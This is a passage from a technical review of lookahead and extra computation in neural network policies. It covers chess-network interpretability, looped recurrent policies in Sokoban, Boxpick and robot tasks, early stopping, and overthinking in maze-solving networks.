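where h_y and h_t are the two squares' activations and U and V are learned matrices. Its accuracy mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes trained on a network with random weights reached 15%. The 92% depends on the choice of puzzles, since the network had to favour the right third move once it reached that position, and the opponent's reply had to be predictable.

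### Longer lines and alternative moves

If each layer added another move to the line, moves further ahead should become important in later layers. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the same experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth.

How much the fifth move's landing square mattered depended on which moves shared a square. It mattered a lot when the opponent had just captured on the square of the player's third move, but hardly at all when the fifth move captured the piece that the opponent had just moved. The effects for the seventh move were small, and when every later move landed on a new square, a probe did only slightly better on the trained network than on one with random weights. Cruz's claim that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead therefore has strong evidence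 for five moves but weak evidence for seven.

In some patterns, L12H12 carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's, and in a few it also carries a little from the seventh move's square. This doesn't fit a process in which each layer passes information back by one turn. A single head can cover several distances at once because it applies the same weights to every pair of squares, though the network doesn't reuse weights from layer to layer. Cruz lists patterns of moves that don't follow the rule. The rule also describes only how information about later moves reaches the first move, not how earlier layers worked out those moves.

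Cruz also looked for signs that the network considers more than one line. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met the conditions, which included two first moves with probabilities of at least 30% each. Altering the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network's support for each of the two candidate moves in the same position therefore depends partly on what the player could do next.

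That comes closer to search than anything Jenner and colleagues tested. But the move probabilities must add up to 1, so weakening one candidate automatically favours the other, even if the network never compares the two. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles per pattern. Cruz concludes that the results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### How the preferred move changes

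Sandmann and colleagues asked which move the network would choose if it stopped early. They switched off every layer after a given one and passed the activations to the usual output, a method known as the logit lens. They then had the resulting versions of the network play each other in a tournament. On the Elo scale, a player rated 200 points above its opponent scores about 75% of the available game points.

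| Last layer used | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (input only) | 351 |
| 0 | 609 |
| 5 | 993 |
| 10 | 1082 |
| 11 | 1117 |
| 12 | 1356 |
| 13 | 1670 |
| 14 (full network) | 2268 |

The rating never falls with depth, but it rises unevenly. Layers 6 to 10 add only 89 points, while the last four layers add 1,186. The middle layers may still compute useful information that the output can't use yet. At layer 10, information about the third move is on that move's square, and L12H12 moves it to the first move's square just as the rating starts to climb. The timing supports this explanation only tentatively, because the ratings come from whole games and the L12H12 experiments used selected puzzles.

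The preferred move also switches back and forth between layers, which doesn't look like a plan growing longer. In one puzzle whose solution is a knight sacrifice, the early layers favour captures. The sacrifice first leads at layer 6, with a probability of 27%, but a losing queen check has 49% at layer 9. The sacrifice leads again at layer 11, a rook move has 52% at layer 12, and the sacrifice then regains the lead and ends at 88%. In a sample of 10,000 positions, the ranking of moves in the middle layers had almost no correlation with the final ranking.

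A different chess transformer, with eight layers, gives some further evidence that stronger play depends on later layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) measures how much each attention head contributes to the scores of knight forks, moves in which a knight attacks two pieces at once. Raising the network's skill setting without changing its weights increases the average depth of these contributions. This needn't mean that the network looks further ahead, because Jenner and colleagues give the knight fork as an example of a move that a network could choose just from the pattern of pieces on the board.

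### Solutions that the last layer discards

In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favours the correct move but the full network doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these, which they call forgotten puzzles. About 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% the full network chooses a quiet move (neither a capture nor a check).

An intermediate layer could find some of these solutions by luck, since early layers favour captures and most solutions are captures or checks. But in 63% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last computation, the feedforward part of layer 14. A probe also found signs of lookahead in these puzzles, reading the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Among the puzzles where altering activations had revealed lookahead and the correct move ranked first after layer 13, removing the single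 weight in L12H12 dropped the correct move from first place in 30%. So lookahead supports at least some of the discarded answers.

Sandmann and colleagues think that a learned preference for safe moves overrides these answers. To test this, they changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original network had failed, but failed 129 that the original had solved.

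The experiment shows that caution contributes to the failures, but the edit may do more than uncover answers that lookahead had already found. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before the edit. Puzzle solutions are usually aggressive, so a general push toward attacking moves should help whether or not the network has looked ahead.

The last layer still helps overall, adding 598 Elo points. Its errors are not overthinking in the sense used for the DRC, because nobody ran this network longer than it was trained to run.

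### A Sokoban network with no repeated layers

The Sokoban ResNet that Bush and colleagues probed also runs each layer once. Its plan improves from layer to layer, which is preliminary evidence that it progresses more steadily than Leela. They suspect that the DRC also refines its plan across layers as well as ticks.

Part of the difference from Leela comes from what the researchers measured. The Sokoban probes decode a plan, while the logit lens decodes only the next move, which can change several times as the plan behind it improves. When Jenner and colleagues probed Leela for a future move, accuracy also mostly rose with depth. The ResNet also relies on convolutions rather than attention, so it should need more layers to form a long route. Better probe scores in later layers suggest that a network can refine a plan without reusing its weights, though they don't prove that each layer extends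 the plan.

### More computation means more positions

A network without repeated layers can't continue computing on the same position, because its number of layers is fixed before training. It also has no hidden state, so running it again on that position produces the same probabilities. To use more time, Leela has to run the network on other positions, as its external search does.

Sandmann and colleagues gave the full engine different search budgets on the forgotten puzzles. One node means playing the network's preferred move, and each further node adds a position to the search. Separately, they tested a version that takes its move probabilities from layer 13 instead of layer 14:

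| Search budget (nodes) | Solved, normal network | Solved, probabilities from layer 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

(The engine counts as solving a puzzle here if it finds the first move. The 0% is there by design, since these are puzzles that the network fails.)

Extra search helps far more here than in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tests of MuZero. The comparison is biased towards Leela, because the puzzles were chosen from those the network got wrong and Leela's search uses the exact rules of chess. The search starts with the same move probabilities that produced the mistake, so it needs more nodes to find the right move when these favour the wrong one.

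In 97% of forgotten puzzles, the network's value estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Evaluating the position after each move would therefore have been enough to prefer the correct one, but a single pass through the network evaluates only the current position.

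## Policies with the same parameters and more recurrent computation

Each of Leela's 15 layers has its own weights, so adding layers to such a network adds both parameters and computation, and either could explain better play. In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) proved that some tasks need more computation than a given time limit allows, however good the policy. They then separated the effect of computation from that of parameters by training policies that apply one block of weights up to ten times per decision, which adds computation without adding parameters.

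### Policies as programs with a time limit

The theory represents a policy as a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one step at a time. The machine receives the state as a string of n binary digits and halts after choosing one of two possible actions. A policy is t-bounded if it takes at most t(n) steps on every input of length n, and Π_t is the set of all t-bounded policies. The environment is deterministic.

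Ghugare and colleagues also assume that every policy's program is shorter than K_max bits, however long the input is. K_max can be any size, but it has to be fixed in advance. Real networks meet this condition because their weights and code occupy a finite amount of memory.

The main theorem compares two time limits, g(n) and t(n), where g(n) becomes negligible next to t(n)/log t(n) as n grows. For example, g(n) could be n² and t(n) could be n³. (Both must be "time-constructible", a technical condition that ordinary functions like these satisfy.) For any such pair, there is a task with these properties:

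- An optimal policy exists that runs within a constant multiple of t(n) steps.
- Every policy in Π_g earns a return that is lower by an arbitrarily large amount.

The proof adapts the time hierarchy theorem, a result about which problems a computer can solve within a time limit. Each state in the task consists of the program of some machine M, followed by a 1 and a string of zeros. Another machine, D, simulates M on that state for a limited time and outputs the opposite of M's output. The correct action is D's output. The agent takes one action and receives a reward of 0 if it is correct and −R if it is wrong.

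Any policy in Π_g is a machine, so some states contain its program. If such a state also has enough zeros, D has time to finish simulating the policy and output a different action, so the policy's action is wrong.

How many zeros are enough depends on the program, because longer programs take longer to simulate. The limit K_max provides a single number that works for all of them. If the task draws programs uniformly from all strings of up to K_max bits, a policy meets its own program with probability 1/(2^{K_max+1} − 2). Its expected return is therefore at most

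−R / (2^{K_max+1} − 2),

while the optimal policy earns 0. The gap is arbitrarily large only because R can be. With a penalty of 1 and programs of at most 100 bits, the guaranteed loss is about 4 × 10⁻³¹.

Another theorem covers longer horizons. The horizon is the fewest moves needed to reach the goal. Each correct action now removes one symbol from the end of the state, and a wrong action ends the episode with no reward. The agent earns R when only the program is left, so longer strings mean longer horizons. The training tasks have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them, and a fast policy can store all the answers. This policy matches the optimal policy in training, but it fails on infinitely many longer tasks, including those that contain its own program and enough zeros.

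### What the theorems leave open

The proof constructs these tasks, and nobody has shown that Sokoban or any other task in the experiments is one of them. The theorems also require t(n) to exceed g(n) by a factor that keeps growing with n. Running a block ten times takes only ten times as long as running it once, whatever the size of the input, so the theorems can't be used to predict whether a network with ten steps will beat a network with one.

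They also don't show which policy training will find. The larger set of policies includes the one that stores the training answers, which earns full reward in training. More computation makes a general solution possible without making training any more likely to find it.

The theorems also do not support lookahead in particular. The hard part of the constructed task is simulating a program, and the one-step version has no later moves to look ahead to.

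The results qualify Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy never thinks. That proof allows the policy to be any function of the state, no matter how hard it is to compute. When each decision has a time limit, extra computation can help even the best available policy. However, Hanna and Corrado asked when an agent learns to choose to think, while Ghugare and colleagues set the number of computation steps themselves.

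### One block, applied up to ten times

The recurrent block keeps a hidden state c, which starts at zero for every decision. Given the encoded observation x, each step computes

f_i = σ(A[x, tanh(c_i)])

u_i = tanh(B[x, tanh(c_i)])

c_{i+1} = f_i ⊙ c_i + (1 − f_i) ⊙ u_i

where A and B are learned linear layers and σ maps any number into the range 0 to 1. Each entry of the new state is a weighted average of its old value and a proposed new one, so Ghugare and colleagues call the block an interpolation recurrent unit (IRU). IRU-(10) is a network that applies it ten times. A shortcut also adds the previous state to the result of each step. The block has no convolutions and so doesn't need a board seen from above. Unlike the DRC, it can't continue a computation from one move to the next.

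The researchers tested it on 31 tasks of three kinds. In Boxpick, an agent on a 6×6 grid picks up boxes and carries them to targets. In Lights Out, pressing a switch flips its neighbours, and the agent has to reach a given pattern. The other 25 tasks come from OGBench, a set of simulated robot and navigation tasks that agents learn from a fixed dataset.

They compared the IRU with an ordinary feedforward network that has a similar number of parameters, and with a ResNet that has the same depth as the unrolled IRU. In Boxpick, they report 500,000 parameters for the IRU and 3 million for the ResNet. These are the success rates on the training tasks, with the spread over five random seeds:

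| Task | IRU-(10) | ResNet | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, 3 boxes, neighbouring quarters | 99.7 ± 0.1% | 99.7 ± 0.2% | 60.5 ± 14.2% |
| Boxpick, 4 boxes, neighbouring quarters | 99.6 ± 0.1% | 98.8 ± 1.3% | 34.1 ± 2.1% |
| Boxpick, 1 of 4 boxes misplaced | 95.0 ± 5.7% | 90.6 ± 4.3% | 73.2 ± 3.0% |
| Boxpick, 2 of 4 boxes misplaced | 98.9 ± 1.9% | 82.5 ± 13.5% | 64.3 ± 3.8% |
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100 ± 0% | 84.2 ± 17.4% | 0.5 ± 0.7% |
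| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3 ± 10.5% | 0.3 ± 0.4% | 1.6 ± 0.0% |

The IRU outperformed the feedforward network by a large margin in every task. Its final performance was clearly better than the ResNet's only in some tasks, but it usually learned faster. After a tenth of the training on four boxes in neighbouring quarters, the IRU succeeded 88.0% of the time and the ResNet 45.7%.

It is less clear that the ResNet used as much computation as the IRU. Ghugare and colleagues describe its computation as similar to the IRU's in one place and about double in another, but the layer sizes they give for Lights Out suggest it used less. The ResNet's 20 layers of 64 units need about 80,000 multiplications per decision, while ten steps of the IRU need about 330,000, because each IRU layer uses two matrices of twice the width. The largest gap in the table may therefore be due to the IRU's greater computation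 as well as its reuse of weights.

Comparing IRUs with different numbers of steps avoids this problem, because only the computation changes. In Boxpick and the robot-arm tasks, increasing the steps from one to ten improved performance by up to ten times. In Boxpick and Lights Out, performance often peaked at five steps, and in the OGBench navigation tasks extra steps helped only slightly. Ghugare and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of steps, so the experiment doesn't show what happens if a trained policy runs for more steps.

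### Tasks longer than those in training

For some Boxpick tests, the agent trained with one or two misplaced boxes and was then tested with four. For others, it trained on moving boxes between neighbouring quarters of the grid and was then tested on moving them between opposite quarters. Lights Out tests used patterns that needed more presses than any in training.

The IRU beat the feedforward network on all these tests and the ResNet on most of them (four of six according to the text, four of five according to a figure caption). The results appear only as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The difference was clearest in 4×4 Lights Out, where the other networks almost never succeeded. In earlier work, several standard algorithms with ordinary networks had scored zero in Boxpick with four boxes in opposite quarters.

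These results fit the second theorem's distinction between a general method and stored answers. They are weaker evidence for lookahead, especially in Lights Out. The order of presses doesn't matter in that game, and pressing a switch twice has no effect, so a solution is just a set of switches. Whether a switch is in the set depends on if the number of lit lights in a particular group is odd or even. A network that learns these rules can solve long tasks as well as short ones without predicting the result of any press.

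The 3×3 version also shows that a network can fail even when it has enough computation. The feedforward network's four hidden layers of 256 units could easily compute nine odd-or-even rules, but it solved only 0.5% of tasks. It probably failed to learn a solution it could have represented, and the IRU may have succeeded mainly because it is easier to train on such rules.

### Better data or a better learner?

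A policy with more computation might explore better and so collect better training data. To test this, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second, passive agent on the data that an active agent collected. The largest improvement came when a passive agent with five computation steps learned from an active agent with one. The one-step agent's data contained nearly everything needed to learn a good policy, although that agent couldn't learn it. A one-step passive agent that learned from a five-step active agent did worse than a one-step agent that collected its own data.

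They also estimated how much each decision gains from computation. Suppose a one-step policy replaces a five-step policy for n moves, after which the five-step policy takes over again. The value of compute is the resulting loss,

v_5(s_0) − [r_1 + γr_2 + … + γ^{n−1}r_n + γ^n v_5(s_n)],

where v_5 is the value of following the five-step policy and the rewards come from the one-step policy's moves. In Boxpick, the loss grew with n, peaked in the first half of the episode, and approached zero once most boxes were in place. This suggests that decisions differ in how much computation they need, although part of the loss may simply reflect that the two policies have different weights.

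A repeated block of ordinary residual layers didn't benefit from extra steps in the same way. An LSTM did slightly better than the IRU, but it had twice the parameters and ran at half the speed. The gates seem to matter, perhaps because they let the network keep results from earlier steps.

Ghugare and colleagues list two main limitations: their policies use the same number of steps in every state, and they didn't test transformers. Looped Actor addresses both. Rusch and colleagues extended the theory to policies that can stop early. They proved that on some tasks such a policy needs a number of steps proportional to n on average, while every optimal policy with a fixed running time needs more than n².

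They also compared Looped Actor with a transformer that applies the same block once and with one that stacks 16 blocks with separate weights. In Boxoban, the single block learned almost nothing, and Looped Actor solved about twice as many levels as the 16-block network, which has 16 times the parameters. On 20 OGBench robot tasks, Looped Actor averaged 69.7%, the 16-block network 68.5% and the single block 33.0%. The gain on the robot tasks came from applying more blocks in sequence, and sharing weights made little difference there, though it helped in Boxoban.

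### Dividing a fixed budget between layers and memory

Neither Looped Actor nor the IRU keeps a hidden state between moves. Anokhin and colleagues divided a fixed amount of computation per move in different ways and found that agents with such a state need fewer layers.

Their Sokoban networks have L layers, each containing E blocks, or experts, that work in parallel and are d channels wide. The computation per move is roughly

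W ≈ L · E · C(d),

where C(d) is the cost of one expert. With W fixed, adding layers means having fewer or narrower experts in each layer. The experts in a layer read the same shared state, and the network adds up their outputs to form the next one. For each depth, the researchers selected the combination of E and d with the best training return. They then tested it on 1,000 unfiltered levels after 50 million training steps, with these success rates over three seeds:

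| Layers | Small budget, state kept | Small budget, state reset | Large budget, state kept | Large budget, state reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 ± 3.7% | 3.2 ± 0.0% | 96.2 ± 0.9% | 4.6 ± 0.5% |
| 2 | 91.9 ± 1.1% | 30.5 ± 1.0% | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 52.9 ± 0.7% |
| 4 | 92.7 ± 1.0% | 59.6 ± 3.8% | 98.7 ± 0.2% | 78.5 ± 0.6% |
| 8 | 86.1 ± 2.4% | 74.6 ± 3.9% | 95.7 ± 1.4% | 92.0 ± 0.3% |
| 16 | 79.0 ± 1.0% | 73.2 ± 3.0% | 88.6 ± 3.8% | 93.0 ± 0.4% |

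The medium budget follows the same pattern. Performance peaks at 96.7% with four layers when the agent keeps its state, and at 86.7% with eight layers when it doesn't. The difference between two and four layers is too small to mean much with three seeds, but both are clearly better than eight at the small budget.

Without memory, parallel computation can't replace sequential computation. At the width where the small budget allows only one expert, the large budget allows 58, but a single-layer agent still solves fewer than 5% of levels. With memory, a single-layer agent solves 86%, because each move continues the computation from the previous one. By its tenth move, a two-layer agent with memory has run 20 layers in sequence, compared with 16 for the 16-layer agent without memory.

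Probes support this account. In large-budget agents, the four-layer network's plan for its own path was more complete at first, but the two-layer network's plan caught up over the next few moves. This is possible in Sokoban because the first moves are often easy. Memory wouldn't reduce the number of layers needed in a task where every observation posed a new problem that needed an immediate answer.

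Narrower layers may explain part of the decline beyond four layers, but difficulty in training probably contributes too. At the large budget, the 16-layer networks with and without memory have the same number and width of experts, yet the solve rate is 4.4 points lower with memory. The network with memory could have matched the other by ignoring its memory, so training must have failed to find a solution that good. Anokhin and colleagues acknowledge that training through many moves may make deep recurrent networks harder to optimise. Two to four layers may therefore be the best depth for their training method, and a better method might make more layers useful.

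### Hundreds of layers with new weights

*1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) added depth without reusing weights. Its agents learn to reach goals through contrastive reinforcement learning. A critic network learns to recognise which goals lie later on the same trajectory as a given state and action, and the actor, or policy network, learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly for the current goal. The score is the number of time steps, out of 1,000, that the agent spends near its goal.

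Going from 4 layers to 64 raised the score from 308 to 762 for a robot arm pushing an object, from 61 to 441 for a four-legged robot in a large maze, and from 13 to 649 for a humanoid. Scores often jumped at a particular depth. The humanoid threw itself toward the goal with 4 layers and walked with 16. In a maze with a wall in the way, it kept improving up to 1,024 layers, although the actor had only 512 because it was unstable at the full depth.

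The added parameters alone don't explain these gains. In three environments, doubling the depth from 4 layers to 8 improved performance more than widening the 4-layer network from 256 units to 2,048, even though widening adds far more parameters.

Wang and colleagues also trained the four-legged robot on goals at most 3 units from its start and tested it on goals up to 6 units away, around a wall. With 4-layer networks, the robot reached only the nearest test goal, and with 64-layer networks it sometimes reached the farthest. In a related maze, the 4-layer critic rated places by their straight-line distance from the goal, while the 64-layer critic's ratings followed the corridor.

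Only part of this computation happens at test time, because the agent uses the critic only in training. In the arm-pushing task, deepening the critic helped more than deepening the actor, so much of the gain there must come from better training of the policy. The Lights Out results for the IRU also do not show how much of the gain comes from test-time computation, because the value network uses the recurrent block too but serves only to train the policy. Rusch and colleagues avoided this problem on OGBench by looping only the actor.

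### Whether the findings conflict

Ghugare and colleagues found that more steps per decision help, and Anokhin and colleagues found that a few layers are enough. These results are compatible because the IRU starts each decision with a blank hidden state, and the networks in the Sokoban table that also reset their state improve greatly with depth. Extra IRU steps add computation, while extra layers in the Sokoban networks take computation away from the experts in each layer. The fall from 92.7% to 86.1% between four and eight layers therefore doesn't mean that adding four layers to an otherwise unchanged network would hurt it.

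Results differ on how much it matters which agent collects the training data. Wang and colleagues trained deep and shallow learners on data from the same collecting agent. The deep learner did much better when the collector was deep, but both did badly when it was shallow. Ghugare and colleagues found that a one-step agent's data was nearly good enough. The difference in tasks probably explains the disagreement. An agent with a poor policy can still reach most situations in a 6×6 grid by chance, but a humanoid that falls over immediately never collects data about walking.

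The results also differ on where depth helps. Wang and colleagues saw no benefit beyond four layers with several standard temporal-difference algorithms, which learn values from their own later estimates, and contrastive learning from fixed datasets mostly got worse with depth. The IRU improved with more steps under temporal-difference algorithms, including on fixed datasets. But reusing weights can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer with 16 separate blocks also did well on OGBench. The type of layer and the training method evidently matter too.

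None of these studies shows how best to divide a fixed budget between repeated passes on the same observation and memory across moves. Anokhin and colleagues left out repeated passes, and the IRU and Looped Actor have no memory between moves. The DRC has both, but its original depth comparison varied only layers and ticks. Rusch and colleagues list the interaction between memory and a variable number of loops as an open question.

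## Running a trained policy for more or fewer loops

A policy trained with one number of loops might also work with another, so it could run longer on hard decisions or stop early on easy ones. *FlexLoop* (September 2026) tested early stopping on policies like those of Ghugare and colleagues and found that ordinary training makes a looped policy depend heavily on the number of loops it trained with.

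### Policies that work only at their last loop

The IRU policies were usually trained with five loops. After training, the output layer received the hidden state from each loop, and the agent acted on the result. In almost all of the 30 tasks, the policy was reliable after the fifth loop and ineffective after the earlier ones. LSTM policies had the same problem.

Ordinary training evaluates only the last loop's output, so it does not directly train the earlier outputs to be useful. A short proof in the paper describes an extreme case, a network that uses the same weights in every loop and whose hidden state counts the loops. Its output layer gives the worst possible policy while the count is below K and the best possible one when the count reaches K. The network is therefore nearly optimal with K loops but nearly as bad as possible with fewer.

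The experiment doesn't show that the early loops compute nothing useful. The hidden state after three loops might contain most of a plan in a form that the output layer can't use, because that layer was trained only on the state after the fifth. The same question came up with the middle layers of the chess network. Freezing the looped block and training a new output layer for each loop would help answer it.

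### Training the earlier loops

The remedy in *FlexLoop* is to take a finished policy and train it further on the loss

L_RL + λ/(K−1) · Σ_{k=1}^{K−1} D(π_{k+1}, π_k).

L_RL is the original reinforcement learning loss, which still applies only to the last loop. π_k is the policy after k loops, D measures the difference between two policies, and λ sets the weight of the second term. That term trains the fourth loop's policy to match the fifth's, the third's to match the fourth's, and so on. The gradient from each pair goes only through the earlier policy, so the term doesn't directly pull the later policy toward the earlier one.

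Both parts of the loss were necessary in a Boxpick task with four boxes. Continuing the original training without the copying term barely improved the early loops. Using the copying term alone or setting λ too high hurt performance on unfamiliar tasks. Training every loop directly on rewards made the last loop worse.

The paper gives a bound on what stopping early can cost. If J_k is the expected return after k loops, R_max the largest reward in absolute value and δ the largest difference between neighbouring policies in any situation (measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

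|J_k − J_K| ≤ 2R_max/(1−γ)² · (K−k) · √(δ/2).

This guarantee is weak in practice, so the case for the method rests on the experiments. The expected returns of two policies can never differ by more than 2R_max/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99, the bound for a single skipped loop is below this maximum only if δ is below 0.0002. The bound also depends on the largest difference in any situation, while training lowers the average difference over sampled situations.

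### How many loops the policy saves

At test time, the policy stops when its action probabilities change by less than a threshold from one loop to the next. It always runs a minimum number of loops and never more than five. The researchers tuned the threshold for each environment. These are the results over three seeds, compared with the original policy, which always runs five loops:

| Task | Average loops | Success, early stopping | Success, original policy |
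|---|---|---|---|
| Boxpick, training tasks | 4.50 | 98.9 ± 0.2% | 98.9 ± 0.3% |
| Boxpick, unfamiliar tasks | 4.46 | 77.8 ± 5.5% | 76.0 ± 4.3% |
| Lights Out 4×5, training tasks | 2.84 | 74.7 ± 8.1% | 73.2 ± 7.6% |
| Lights Out 4×5, longer tasks | 2.93 | 5.3 ± 3.1% | 1.3 ± 0.4% |
| Robot arm, cubes | 4.75 | 56.9 ± 5.6% | 49.2 ± 11.4% |
| Robot arm, button puzzle | 3.45 | 29.6 ± 2.9% | 29.3 ± 1.0% |
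| Four-legged robot in a maze | 4.80 | 29.2 ± 5.9% | 25.3 ± 3.4% |
| Point in a maze | 3.28 | 39.5 ± 0.4% | 39.6 ± 0.3% |

Early stopping saves 43% of the loops in Lights Out, but only about 10% in Boxpick and 4% for the four-legged robot. Success rates stay about the same. The small increases are mostly within the spread between seeds, and the new policy also had more training.

In the examples from successful episodes, the policy ran more loops near turns and goals in the maze, and when a robot arm switched between subtasks. It ran two or three loops while the arm pressed a button. This makes sense if harder decisions take longer to settle, but a few successful episodes can't show how well the number of loops tracks difficulty in general.

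More loops help on some tasks. On unfamiliar tasks with four boxes, a policy trained with five loops succeeded 51% of the time, and one trained with ten succeeded 66%. After the extra training, the ten-loop policy could hardly stop early and averaged 9.4 loops. *FlexLoop* leaves to future work the question of running a policy for more loops than it was trained with.

### A robot policy that starts from noise

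*Recurrent-Depth VLA* (Tur, Naghiyev and colleagues, 2026) presents a policy designed from the start to work with many different numbers of loops. The policy is a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. It learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, so it can show how looped policies behave but not what they learn from rewards.

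A language model with about 500 million parameters first processes the images and the instruction. The action part of the network then works in three stages:

- An opening block turns eight learned vectors into a summary of the scene, using features from the language model's middle layer.
- A looped block updates a separate set of eight vectors, the scratchpad, which starts as random noise. Every loop receives the scratchpad, the opening block's summary, the language model's final features and the robot's current position.
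- A closing block turns the scratchpad into a short sequence of movements.

During training, the number of loops varied randomly, averaging about 32, and the correction signal passed back through only the last eight. This trained the looped block to improve scratchpads at many stages of completion, without depending on a particular loop being the last.

Tur and colleagues then ran the trained policy with different numbers of loops on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks:

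| Loops | All tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 15.0% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| 8 | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| 12 | 93.0% | 84.8% |
| 16 | 92.8% | 85.2% |
| 24 | 93.1% | 86.6% |
| 32 | 92.1% | 84.4% |

The policy reaches nearly its full success rate with a quarter of the average number of loops used in training. The IRU policies failed when they stopped even one or two loops early. Training with random loop counts is a likely reason for this difference, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

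The steep early rise is weak evidence of lookahead because the scratchpad starts as noise, and the first few loops may mostly replace that noise with information about the scene. Tasks did need different numbers of loops, though. One long task rose from 6% to nearly 80% with the second loop, while another stayed at 0% until the third, when it reached about 70%. The table also provides little evidence about running beyond the trained depth, since its maximum of 32 loops is about the training average. Tur and colleagues acknowledge that adding loops past some optimal number may make the policy worse.

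They also let the policy decide when to stop. It stops when the squared difference between two successive predictions of the movements falls below a threshold. They describe this as stopping when the latent state converges, although the rule compares predicted movements. The best version of the rule averaged 7.9 loops and succeeded 92.5% of the time. Tur and colleagues present this as a 34% reduction from a fixed 12 loops, but a fixed 8 loops did just as well, at 92.6%. With a looser threshold, the simplest version averaged 4.3 loops and succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 84.1% for a fixed 4 loops. Choosing the number of loops separately for each decision therefore brought no clear benefit here.

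### Settling and drifting

*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "overthinking" for declines like the DRC's after 16 thinking steps. Repeatedly updating a single number is enough to show how such a decline can happen.

Suppose the correct answer is 1, and a network trains with five loops from a starting value of 0. One possible update adds 0.2 to x on every loop. Another replaces x with (x + 1)/2, which moves it halfway to 1. The table also includes runs that start from 3:

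| Loops | Add 0.2, from 0 | Add 0.2, from 3 | Halfway to 1, from 0 | Halfway to 1, from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.969 | 1.063 |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.999 | 1.002 |
| 20 | 4 | 7 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

After five loops from 0, the first update, which adds 0.2 per loop, is exactly right, and the second is off by 0.031. Training at a fixed five loops would therefore slightly favour the first update, even though it drifts past the answer in later loops. Training with random loop counts would favour the second update, which settles, because the first is right only at the fifth loop.

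The second update also reaches 1 from any starting value, since each loop halves the remaining error. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls this property path independence. A path-independent network ends up in the same final state, or the same repeating cycle of states, wherever it starts. It can therefore recover from a disturbance partway through, and running it longer won't push it away from an answer it has settled on. Exact value iteration has this property because its update is a contraction.

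A path-independent network can still settle on the wrong answer. An update that moves x halfway to 2 settles just as reliably, but on the wrong number. The final state also has to depend on the problem, so a useful version would be (x + c)/2, where c comes from the input. The network must receive the input on every loop, because a path-independent network that received it only through its starting state would reach the same final state for every problem. The DRC, the IRU and the robot policy all receive their observation on every loop.

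To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues run a network on two problems until it settles, then run it again on each problem, starting from the other problem's final state. A path-independent network reaches the same final state for each problem as it did the first time. Their score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new final states, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

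The score correlated strongly with accuracy on problems harder than those in training. Anil and colleagues also changed path independence directly, in networks trained to tell whether the number of 1s so far in a string is odd or even. Starting from random states or varying the number of loops during training raised both the score and accuracy on longer strings. Penalising the network for returning to the same state lowered both. These experiments are better evidence than the correlation that path independence improves accuracy, although each change could also have affected training in other ways. All of these networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards.

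### Mazes larger than those in training

Supervised maze solvers provide the clearest tests of running a network for more loops than it was trained with, because researchers can change a maze's size and layout separately. The network is given a picture of a maze with the start and end marked, and learns from examples to colour in the path between them. It isn't a reinforcement learning agent and doesn't move through the maze.

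Bansal and colleagues trained a network on 9×9-pixel mazes with at most 30 loops. With more loops, it solved 59×59 mazes and many 201×201 mazes. An earlier network of this kind had managed 13×13 mazes. Unlike that network, theirs receives the maze on every loop, and part of its training starts from unfinished solutions. In that part, the network runs for a random number of loops without any correction, then learns to reach the answer in a random number of further loops. This training discourages it from counting loops, the trick behind the extreme case in the proof above.

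Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, tested Bansal and colleagues' network and one from Anil and colleagues on other kinds of harder maze. With 3,000 loops, Bansal and colleagues' network solved all 100 test mazes of each size up to 99×99. Anil and colleagues' network did worse above 59×59, and running it for 3,000 loops instead of 1,000 didn't change its results because it had already settled on an answer, sometimes a wrong one.

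Extra loops did not help with two other changes to the mazes. Every training maze began at a dead end, so only one corridor led away from the start. When Knutson and colleagues allowed several corridors, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for Bansal and colleagues' network and to 94% for the other network. The researchers also opened some walls to create circular routes, which the training mazes never had. Accuracy dropped steeply, and the outputs stopped changing after 30 loops.

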